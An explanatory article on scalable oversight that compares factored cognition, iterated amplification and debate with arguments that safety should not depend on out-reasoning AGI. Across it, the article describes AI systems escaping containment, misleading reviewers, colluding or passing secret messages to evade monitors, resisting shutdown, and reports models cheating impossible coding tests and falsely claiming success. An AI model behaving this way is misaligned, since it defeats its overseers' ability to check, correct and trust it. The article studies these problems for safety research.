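# Can humans oversee AGI by splitting problems into parts, or should oversight not depend on out-reasoning it?

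## Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several of its best-known proposals rely on factorised oversight, which splits a question too hard for one person into smaller ones that people can answer or check. The systems at issue are forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. Overseeing them is difficult when they are more capable than people. An overseer is the person, or the group of people with AI help, who judges such a system's outputs and so decides what to reward and allow. Since 2018 researchers have argued over whether splitting questions can let overseers know as much as the system they oversee, and whether a safety plan should require this.

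### Why training needs a judge

Developers shape an AI system largely by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the score can come from. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network are "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well an AI system did it. Waiting for results is far too slow for training when a policy may take years to show its effects. Overseers therefore have to judge ahead of the results, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) points out, and that becomes a problem once the system is more capable than they are.

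Clients of human experts face the same difficulty. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019), a talk from the research non-profit Ought, describes someone choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it will save money and time overall over ten years. The client lacks the medical knowledge to decide alone, and so also cannot tell which expert gave the better advice. The talk also assumes that the experts care only about the score the client gives them. Under that assumption, an expert who knows of a complication the client would never think to ask about gains nothing by mentioning it.

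Training makes this worse because it pushes a system towards whatever its judge scores highly, including what the judge scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually a fair stand-in for long-term benefit. But a system trained hard to raise it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

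Overseers could refuse everything they do not understand, but this would limit what they gain from the system. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave an example in 2018 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them.

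### One question, split into a tree

The client can settle some smaller questions about eye surgery. If two experts disagree about which considerations the ten most relevant Reddit posts mention, the client can read the posts and reward whoever reported them better. Ought proposed working up from such questions to the hard question through layers of intermediate questions. This forms a decomposition tree, whose leaves are the questions a person can settle directly. The version below keeps Ought's intermediate questions and adds two leaves about cost and complications.

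- Should I have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
  - Which factors should I consider?
    - Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? (Read the posts.)
    - Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention? (Read the trial report.)
  - How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
    - What does the clinic charge, and what have I spent on glasses in ten years? (Look at the price list and the receipts.)
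    - How many patients in the trial reported lasting complications? (Look at the results table.)
  - Given those comparisons, what should I decide?

The client checks the leaves, uses them to decide which expert gave the better list of factors and the better comparison, and uses those judgements to choose between the two overall answers. Ought calls this factored evaluation. The last question has no leaves because it depends on how much the client minds a small risk to their eyesight, which they can't look up in a document. Christiano and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger tree that compares two designs for a city's transit system. The tree breaks the comparison down as far as waiting times, maintenance costs and interest rates on debt, but combining these still requires value judgements about which benefits count and which risks are acceptable.

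Splitting a problem can also fail even when every part is answered correctly. The list of factors may leave out the one that matters for this patient. Or the ten posts may all repeat one clinic's advertising, in which case the client has counted one piece of evidence ten times.

### HCH, iterated amplification and debate

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree in which a client answers a question with help only from copies of themselves. The client gets a short time, say fifteen minutes, and may pass subquestions to copies, who each get the same time and may pass on subquestions in turn. In the eye surgery case, one copy reads the Reddit posts, another compares prices, and another asks further copies to work through the trial's statistics. Each person splits their own question, and nobody sees the whole. Christiano described HCH in 2016 as a precise stand-in for a person's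 enlightened judgement. Nobody could run it with people, so it serves as a target for training methods to approximate. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained on the AI risk podcast AXRP that HCH is appealing for safety because the tree consists entirely of humans trying to give a good answer. But no copy of the client knows any ophthalmology, so the tree has to reconstruct from documents, in fifteen-minute pieces, whatever a surgeon learned over years.

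Iterated amplification aims to train a fast model to behave like such a tree. At first the person answers easy questions alone, and a model learns to imitate the answers. The person then takes a harder question, such as which factors matter in choosing surgery, splits it, sends the pieces to copies of the model and combines their answers. A new model learns to imitate that whole team, and the person starts again with copies of the new model as assistants. After two rounds the model imitates a tree two levels deep, and each further round adds a level. The person chooses the subquestions, although Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated model might eventually choose them instead. Splitting need not be efficient, because the model can still learn from a team that does 10 per cent better than a single copy. After training, the model answers the surgery question directly, without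 the tree, perhaps by a route no person would have taken. Harth noted that it can match the tree only where there is a faster way to reach the tree's answers.

In debate, the AI systems split the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater recommends eye surgery because it will pay for itself within ten years, and the other objects that the client's corneas are too thin for the operation. The first cites the thickness recorded in the client's last eye test, and the client compares it with the clinic's published minimum. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to one part of the argument, so the client only has to check one number. That can be enough because an opponent trying to win will attack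 the weakest part, so an argument that holds up there is probably sound elsewhere. This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regarded its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter. A single transcript is also limited evidence, because, as Barnes cautioned, a win counts only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. The hope is that, after many debates, a model has learned that correct answers win.

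### What it means to be epistemically competitive

Barnes described the aim of such methods as creating "an overseer that knows all the things the model knows". Overseers who meet that standard are epistemically competitive with the system, meaning that, with the scheme's help, they know everything it knows that bears on whether its answer or proposed action is good. For example, someone judging its advice on eye surgery needs to know what it has learned about corneas and complication rates, but doesn't need its knowledge of chess.

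Knowledge in this sense includes more than what a system could state. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) considers an image classifier found by searching for programs that predict labels well. The classifier may respond to a curve typical of dog pictures, and its record on past pictures is a reason to trust it on new ones. A competitive overseer would need that information too. The formal version of this standard, epistemic dominance, requires that one set of beliefs capture, from a given viewpoint, everything useful in another. Christiano asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally cannot understand it. Barnes thought debate handles learned patterns of this kind badly. If a debater claims that a rule of thumb fit all the training data, the judge can hardly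 check all of it.

Epistemic competitiveness would be enough to catch deliberate wrongdoing, because overseers who knew everything the system knew would know whether it was deceiving them. They could also use any information that it might use for its own ends. Barnes was less sure that overseers need to know this much, and hoped that they do not.

Discussions of oversight often conflate knowing as much as the system with being as capable as it and being able to check what it says. An overseer can be more capable than the system and still know less. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for producing an action y. B cares about the action's true value, U(y), but can base the reward only on an estimate, B(y). If that estimate is efficient relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict where it will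 go wrong, then A does best by aiming for what B really wants. But A may know things about y that B doesn't, because A produced it. For example, a mediocre painter may sell a distinguished critic a picture that the painter knows is a copy of an obscure original, without the critic realising it.

Equal knowledge does not require equal capability. A team that needs a year to work out what the system worked out in a second is much less capable, but at the end of the year it knows the same thing. This is why a tree of ordinary people could in principle be competitive with a system that outperforms each of them individually.

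An overseer can sometimes check an answer without the ability or knowledge needed to produce it. Irving and colleagues observed that nobody much weaker than AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, can judge one of its moves, but even a novice can watch two copies of it play out the game and count the score. The novice then knows who won, but not why the move was good. A check also covers only what somebody has put forward. The client who confirms the price of the operation learns nothing about a complication that neither expert mentioned. Barnes called it a "scary position" to face a model that knows a lot it is not telling.

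### The dispute and its parties

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, think a safety plan should not depend on people keeping up with an AGI's reasoning. They also doubt that splitting problems into parts would let people keep up. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Ought have worked on oversight methods in the hope that people with well-organised AI help can know or check enough to oversee a system more capable than themselves.

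Whether people can oversee AGI by splitting problems depends a good deal on whether they must find the right splits themselves (strong factored cognition) or only verify splits that someone else supplies (weak factored cognition). Ought studied this question experimentally, and its list of its own work, *Factored Cognition*, runs from a talk in May 2018 to a tutorial on language-model programs in September 2022. Work on oversight now happens mainly at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works. The sides are closer than they may appear. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that existing protocols such as debate can yet supervise AI systems that do safety research.

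### AI work that few people evaluate

By late 2026, AI companies were accepting much work that their staff had not closely examined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collected reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. That definition does not require the person to understand the output. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote of barely looking at raw code any more.

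Much of this is a matter of volume, since experts could follow the code if they had time to read it. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more than humans can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, without letting them use AI to answer, and that work stop until those people can explain it between them. Even people who passed would fall short of epistemic competitiveness, because the auditors would not expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry already understands.

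Other work is hard to judge even with unlimited time. A computer can check the mathematical proofs that AI systems now produce, but no comparable test exists for whether a body of experiments shows that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They expect the errors to collect where reviewers are least likely to look, because training has selected for work that reviewers approve of. Misconduct by current models is often easier to catch. In tests using coding tasks that were impossible to complete, the testers knew in advance that any success was false. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

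When a safety assessment is split among AI agents that share training data and weights, the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Their combined findings can then create unwarranted confidence, even if each finding is sound and states its uncertainty honestly. Bowkis and colleagues know of no good way for debate or related protocols to handle this problem. These protocols have also hardly been tried outside research settings, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

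## The case against depending on people to out-reason an AGI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth think a plan has already gone wrong if overseers have to out-reason a more capable system to stay safe. In their view, the mistake was building such a system, so better protocols would not resolve their objection. Yudkowsky made most of the argument between 2015 and 2018, largely on Arbital, and returned to it with Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements. Wentworth added the argument that people are bad at judging work they could not do themselves.

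### Plans in which the system searches and finds nothing

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states Yudkowsky's rule: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." Under this rule, designers of an AI with an off-switch should begin by asking how to build a system that wants the switch to exist. If they begin by asking how to guard the switch, they have already accepted a system that would disable it if it could. Similarly, if a system isn't ready for the internet, they should aim for one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it were connected.

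This argument treats an AI as a search through possible strategies. An AI told to put a strawberry on a plate looks for a strategy that achieves that result. If its designers disconnect its hardware because they fear it will reach the internet, their plan relies on the AI searching for a route to the internet and finding none. This works only if they have closed every route, including kinds they never thought of, and they can hardly be confident of that when the list of routes came from their own imaginations. Yudkowsky's examples of such routes are a computer that sends mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, and a system that talks its operators into releasing it. He adds that neither would be unexpected now, since any route a person can write down is one that people can think of.

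Another argument for the rule applies however weak the system is. A program runs because somebody wrote or trained it, so anyone running a computation that looks for ways to hurt people has chosen to run it. Even if the search fails, they have wasted computing power on something they didn't want. Yudkowsky compares this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

The rule still allows defences as fallbacks. Engineers put a concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down, but they don't run the reactor expecting a meltdown and counting on the shell to make it harmless. AGI developers should likewise design a system that doesn't need containment, then keep it off the internet anyway and perhaps put its processors in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The cage is a fallback if an escape attempt would astonish the developers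 and send them looking for the assumption that failed. If they expect attempts and trust the cage to hold, they are depending on it. Human review of an AGI's proposals can also be a fallback, but the rule excludes a plan in which developers expect harmful proposals and rely on reviewers to notice them.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky proposes a thought experiment in which designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If it would then do something terrible, only its ignorance and weakness were preventing this, and the designers should treat that as a bug. Similarly, if NASA engineers discovered that a particular alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines, they would be concerned even if no such alignment was due for a century. The fault would show that the code mishandled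 some more general case. An ordinary oversight arrangement can fail this test. Programmers who watch for jumps in capability, ready to press a pause button, are assuming that no jump will happen too fast for them to react. Arbital recommends a design in which the system itself detects the new capability and stops until somebody approves its use.

Nobody knows how to build a system that follows the rule, so the alternative to relying on human judgement is itself unsolved. A machine that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If its designers make it want a shutdown button to exist, it will want nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever its operators want that, it will want to influence what the operators want. If they make it want to shut down after the press, it may build a second machine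 to get the coffee. Arbital calls implementing the rule "a major open problem". *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an extract from the book's supplements, restates the aim as AI that reliably wants to cooperate with its programmers even though its goals are still imperfect. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried and failed to formally describe a consistent agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it.

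### Options that overseers cannot imagine

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a name to the problem of the designers with their incomplete list. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for a group of people when they can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't sharply predict what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, although the novice can be sure that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. The usual cause is superior ability. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. But the article also allows for an agent that is less capable than people overall and still surprises them, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

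Overseers face a harder problem when they would not recognise a strategy as a good one even after seeing it. Someone in the eleventh century could see how running river water over a house's surfaces would cool it, but would not see how the device in a drawing of an air conditioner could do so, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. The related entry *Strong uncontainability* defines a strongly uncontainable agent as one whose strategies pass through "causal domains you can't currently model". People who heard such an agent's exact plan would not expect it to work unless they also learned the missing facts.

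That last condition matters a great deal for factorised oversight. A teacher could explain gases and compressors to the householder, perhaps in small steps, and the drawing would then make sense, but a chimpanzee could not follow the explanation at all. *Strong uncontainability* lists it as an open question whether there are useful subjects that humans could not understand even when taught. The air conditioner example can't show whether overseers are in the householder's position or the chimpanzee's, but if they are in the householder's, a system's greater knowledge is a reason to make it explain itself.

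How far the claim holds also depends on the subject. Nobody can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and chemists know enough to be sure that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The claim is stronger in what Yudkowsky's pages call a *Rich domain*, where people can't search all the best strategies and can't easily use what they know to rule out an outcome. Human psychology is one such domain. *AGI Ruin* cites optical illusions, hypnosis and mania as evidence that minds respond to inputs in ways people understand poorly. A system's output can therefore affect the reviewer who reads it.

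Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency, explained in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, is stronger still. A system is epistemically efficient relative to some people if they can't predict the direction of its errors. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but they have no good reason to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high, because it could have used any such reason to correct the estimate. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to them if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy they can think of. An ordinary player who sees a modern chess program make an apparently terrible move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Similarly, if overseers thought they had found a blunder in an efficient AGI's plan to deceive them, they should doubt their own analysis.

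The case doesn't need to assume efficiency. In the discussion under that entry, Christiano objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind once a system is "smarter in every way". Yudkowsky defended the concept but agreed that it is often stronger than the conclusion requires. A system that knows more biology than its overseers could get a dangerous protein design past them while still making mistakes about their budget. The overseers could catch some of its mistakes, which an argument that assumes efficiency leaves out.

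### Outputs that take effect where nobody can check

An overseer who sees the whole of an AGI's output may still not know what effects it will have. *AGI Ruin* argues that these outputs pass through the real world, much of which people don't understand, before they have the consequences that matter. In one of its scenarios, an AGI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. A reviewer could read every letter of those sequences without learning what the proteins would do once somebody mixed them.

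Yudkowsky then argues that this difficulty is unavoidable for the most important tasks. These are "pivotal acts", actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry one out, an AGI's plan for doing so must draw on something they don't know, and Yudkowsky concludes that they won't be able to work out all the plan's results. He adds that an AI whose plans they could fully follow would be much weaker than humans in that subject. People couldn't be sure of fully following the plans of even an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

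The argument moves quickly from the claim that people couldn't devise a plan to the claim that they couldn't check it. People often recognise a solution they couldn't have found, and when a plan contains a new fact, its author can sometimes demonstrate it. Overseers also don't need to foresee all of a plan's results, only to know that none is disastrous. That is still a lot to know about a protein or a new kind of machine, but it's less than Yudkowsky's wording implies they must know.

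Mathematics is the clearest exception. An AI could only propose proofs, and a trusted program could check them with hardly any human contact. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what such an AI could prove that would stop the next AI from causing a catastrophe. "I am safe to use" is an English sentence, and people who could translate it into mathematics for a "giant mess of computations" would know enough about intelligence to design a safe system directly. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs, which makes the exception much larger, but this doesn't show what they could prove to prevent such a catastrophe.

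Overseers can test many designs on a small scale without understanding them, just as the eleventh-century householder could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. But overseers learn little from such tests about a system that behaves well only while it is weak or under test. According to *AGI Ruin*, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people about what it wants, how capable it is, and even whether it understands its situation.

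### Doing X and doing only X

A test can work perfectly and still leave out what matters most. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique of the ideas behind iterated amplification, published with Christiano's replies. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, and score each program on many scrambled cubes by how often it succeeds and how few moves it takes. One program might solve the cube but also vary its use of memory so that the computer sends out mobile-phone signals. If it solves just as many cubes in just as few moves as a program that sends no signals, the two get the same score, and further training on that score won't favour the one that sends no signals.

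Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. The developers can easily check that the program solves the cube (X). They also want to know that nothing optimised it for anything else, but that depends on how the program was produced, which its performance on cubes doesn't reveal. They could add a test for phone signals, but they would need another test for every other hidden purpose, and they can't list them all. A team that wants safety has to solve new problems before it starts training, so it starts later than a team that cares only about X. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this class would add a total of two years to a project.

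Christiano accepted that the problem was real but described its source differently. Training that rewards only X can still produce an agent with its own aim Y, and the agent's actions will then serve both. On this account, hidden side effects come mainly from agents with hidden aims, so an overseer who could see how the agent reached its output might detect them. Christiano proposed a more capable overseer with access to the agent's thinking, for example through a second model that shares the agent's weights and explains its actions. Other methods would look for situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly, or try to prove that it wouldn't. Christiano called both hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

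The two therefore agreed that looking at the finished program is not enough. They disagreed over whether amplification could produce the more capable overseer. Yudkowsky doubted that many people, each working for a day, could jointly reach an understanding that none of them had individually. He did see promise in the part of the approach that relied on imitation, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties, which would remove the problem. But an imitation that merely passes for human could have any hidden purpose that people are unable to detect.

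### Buying expertise without having any

Some overseers would also fail to notice that they were using the wrong tests. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comic video in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and a client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people want, would be in the client's position because they would not know what to ask for or which requests make sense.

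In Wentworth's main example, people wrongly trust a model's answer even though the model isn't deceiving them. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines its internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text, so a manager decides that it isn't lying and that they can trust the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this.

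Choosing a better expert runs into the same difficulty. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham's observation that people who aren't good programmers can't tell who the good ones are. With AI, training takes the place of hiring. A rater who can't distinguish expert alignment research from confident nonsense will reward both, and the model will learn to produce whichever is easier. Trial and error doesn't help if the client never notices the error. Wentworth grants that a better interface can prevent some mistakes, but its designers have to know what those mistakes are. Aircraft designers knew that pilots were confusing the landing-gear lever with the flap control, so they put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

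Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another of the supplements. In 2025, banks still made customers invent passwords full of symbols, eight years after the person who wrote the guidance behind this practice apologised for it. Bank executives may not know which security adviser to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers have shown no ability to tell good plans from bad ones, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply by a critic, quotes the book's main objection to delegating the work to an AI: one able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy".

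A reviewer commenting under Wentworth's essay objects that it neglects the main source of hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than having it. If checking were not generally easier, someone who solved alignment would be no better at persuading others than someone with a wrong solution, which the reviewer doesn't believe. People do buy expertise they lack. Patients can seldom judge a treatment, but other doctors can, and medicine has methods for finding out which treatments work. Nobody yet has comparable experience of aligning systems much more capable than people, so the comparison is less useful for those systems.

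The difficulty also varies within alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* distinguishes work that researchers can evaluate with experiments and formal methods from conceptual work that is harder to evaluate, and proposes automating the first kind to help with the second. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that other sciences also have trouble evaluating AI work, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem, but warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that the solutions may arrive too late. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since a client with partial understanding usually does better than one with none.

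### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The whole case can be put as follows.

1. An AGI working on tasks that people can't do will find strategies that its overseers would not think of and may not recognise as effective.
2. The results of those strategies depend on facts that the overseers don't know, so inspecting an output will not tell them what it will do.
3. Tests and ratings can show that an output does what people asked for, but not that it does nothing else.
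4. Overseers without expertise in a subject can't reliably pick out good work in it, and often won't know that they have failed.
5. If an AGI is looking for harmful outputs that its overseers will approve, they therefore can't be confident that it will find none.
6. Once an AGI is capable enough, approving one such output could be a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.
7. A safety plan should therefore not depend on overseers out-reasoning the AGI. Developers should build a system that isn't looking for ways past them, and keep human checks as a fallback.

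The conclusion is a design rule supported by analogies and informal argument, not by a theorem. Yudkowsky doesn't claim anything stronger in *AGI Ruin*. He writes in the preamble that none of the difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle, given a century and unlimited retries. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book found its central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Engineers can reasonably adopt a safety rule without a proof, as they did with containment shells. Still, although the analogies show that a more knowledgeable party can get something past a less knowledgeable one, they don't show how often this would happen to overseers with good methods.

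### Whether the system has to be trying to mislead

The fifth premise concerns a system that is trying to get around its overseers, but the second and fourth also apply to an honest system. An honest system might design a drug with a side effect that neither it nor anyone else foresees, and its overseers would be no better able to notice the problem. The non-adversarial principle doesn't help here, because a system that doesn't resist having an off-switch can still fail to predict a drug's effects. Honesty does make oversight easier, since the system will tell its overseers where it is unsure and won't choose the explanation most likely to mislead them. The case therefore supports two recommendations, to avoid building an adversary and to understand more of the system's work, and the second is still needed even if the first succeeds.

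Training can blur the difference between honest error and deception. *AGI Ruin* points out that raters make predictable mistakes, so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately must also learn where they go wrong. It can then earn approval for flawed work without ever planning to deceive anyone.

### Whether overseers must catch every error

Most mistakes are recoverable, and Yudkowsky doesn't ask for perfection. *AGI Ruin* asks for a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The demand for near-certainty comes from the sixth premise. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a sufficiently capable system has to be safe on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", because nobody would survive to try again. Anyone who expects people to survive the failures of even very capable systems can rely on ordinary correction for much longer.

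Catching most errors may still not be enough, because developers can keep asking for proposals until one passes. Suppose that 90 per cent of an AGI's alignment proposals have a fatal flaw, and that reviewers reject 90 per cent of the flawed proposals and approve all the sound ones. Out of 100 proposals they will approve 9 flawed ones and 10 sound ones, so almost half of what they approve is fatally flawed. In general, if a share p of proposals is flawed and reviewers catch a share c of those, the flawed share of approved proposals is p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p). If p is 99 per cent and the reviewers are equally good, that share rises to about 91 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that asking for new ideas until nobody can spot a flaw does not remove the flaws, and this is true even when reviewers catch most flaws, if sound proposals are rare.

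Repeated flawed plans are evidence about the system that submits them, and reviewers who notice the pattern can stop using it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that noticing the problem doesn't let developers fix it. That is true, but a developer who stops using the system still avoids the catastrophe. Whether companies would stop is more a question about their conduct than about the limits of human reasoning.

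### Whether overseers get equal help

The premises look weaker if the overseers have AI help that is as capable as the system they oversee. Christiano raised this point in a discussion of the omnipotence test. He accepted that one part of a large AI system might in theory become far more capable than the others, but he did not expect such gaps to open unnoticed when AI systems were designing the new ones. Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed system should detect a growing gap and either limit the stronger part or shut down. Another participant observed that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed partly about how likely large gaps are, which no design principle can settle.

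Help from AIs as capable as the AGI is useful only if those AIs are on the overseers' side. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight one another, and can offer treasure to informers, but only until the sociopaths realise that they can take the treasure. They also see a dilemma in using AI monitors, which must be capable enough to understand every trick the monitored system might use, yet not so capable that they might betray people themselves.

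*AGI Ruin* describes how two AIs could collude. One secretly wants to make staples and designs microscopic machines, and the other secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its designs, provided the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. Yudkowsky notes that human-level intelligences can't meet this requirement. The argument therefore applies most strongly to using superintelligences to check one another and applies less to helpers near human level, although the 2025 supplement points out that current AIs can already pass each other secret messages.

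### Whether the principle rules out current training

Every model that developers train by scoring its outputs is under pressure to satisfy its grader, even by misleading it if that works. *AGI Ruin* itself makes this point, and notes that replacing the people who give the scores would also work. Adding a detector for bad thoughts does not remove this pressure, because training against the detector favours thoughts it misses as well as better ones. An absolute rule against putting people and AI in this position would therefore forbid most current training, including that of the chatbots people use every day.

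Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence. They respond online to the suggestion that developers must race ahead to do alignment research by writing, "We strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm." This is consistent, but the rule can't help a developer choose between two ways of training a model by reward, because it rules out both.

A less absolute reading would distinguish training that sometimes rewards misleading output from a system that searches for it. Christiano took a similar view in the 2018 exchange, arguing that specific training pressures produce misaligned systems and that developers could learn to recognise and avoid those pressures. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Arbital concedes that searches people want tend to contain searches they don't want, so a capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid being switched off.

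A participant in *The AI Debate Debate*, an online discussion of debate as a safety method, thought that keeping an AI system entirely free of internal conflict was much harder than ensuring that misaligned parts gain no advantage. Christiano's general reply to Yudkowsky was similar. He argued that hidden side effects and unwanted optimisation would trouble every approach to alignment, including the theoretical research that MIRI then favoured, and he preferred to work on those problems directly within a concrete proposal.

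## The case that people can stay competitive by splitting problems

According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the aim of splitting problems is to answer difficult questions through small pieces of work by individuals who don't know the big picture. This fails if some reasoning works well but no team of people, however large, could do it. In his work on universality, Christiano tries to state what would rule this out.

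In one sense, a team of people can do any reasoning a computer can, because a program is a list of simple instructions that enough people could carry out with pencils and paper. But people who ran a chess program this way could beat a grandmaster without learning why any of their moves was good, and overseers need to know what the program has worked out. Computers are still a useful guide to how much extra work this might take. A general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs with only a modest slowdown, and *Towards formalizing universality* looks for teams that could understand any reasoning with a similarly modest amount of extra work.

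### What a program knows

To compare what two systems know, we need a way to say what each believes. Christiano asks a cooperative team directly. But most programs can't answer questions about themselves, and a deceptive one wouldn't answer honestly, so he also infers beliefs from behaviour. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves that it expects a certain line of play to end well for Black. Similarly, if a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, then in that sense it knows that the number is prime.

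Different methods ascribe different beliefs to the same program. Christiano doesn't choose between them, but requires overseers to do at least as well as the beliefs ascribed by any reasonable method. A method is unreasonable if the hard work happens in the method rather than in the program, as when somebody proves a theorem and then says that a pocket calculator believes it. Christiano had no precise test for this and called it the biggest source of informality in the definition. Allowing odd methods does little harm, because a belief is hard to compete with only if the program did real work to make it accurate.

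### Epistemic dominance

No overseer could meet the simplest standard, which is to be more accurate than the system on every question. Even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. For example, a surgeon who learns that a patient is young will rightly lower the estimated risk of a complication, but if this patient then has one, the new estimate was further from the truth than the old one.

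Christiano instead asks whose estimate a third party would trust. Overseers epistemically dominate a system, from that party's viewpoint, if the following holds for every X and Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- E stands for the expectations of the third party, such as an engineer deciding whether to rely on the oversight scheme.
- E₁ stands for the overseers' expectations, and E₂ for those that some reasonable method ascribes to the system.
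- X is any quantity that can't be infinitely large, such as the number of patients in a group of 100 who will have lasting complications after eye surgery.
- Φ is anything the engineer might learn about what the overseers and the system expect, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The overseers dominate the system if, whatever the engineer learns about both sets of beliefs, the engineer's best estimate of X equals the estimate the engineer thinks the overseers would give. Suppose the engineer learns that the overseers' estimate is about 3 complications and the system's is about 8. If the overseers dominate the system, the engineer expects 3. An engineer who settles on 5 thinks the system's estimate carries information the overseers lack, so dominance fails. The overseers can disagree with the system, but they must already have accounted for whatever led to its estimate of 8.

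Christiano limits Φ to simple properties that the engineer could confirm from a finite number of approximate answers. For example, the engineer could confirm that a value is about 3, but not that it is exactly 3. Some limit is necessary to avoid paradoxes when X depends on the overseers' own answers, but he was not sure this was the right one.

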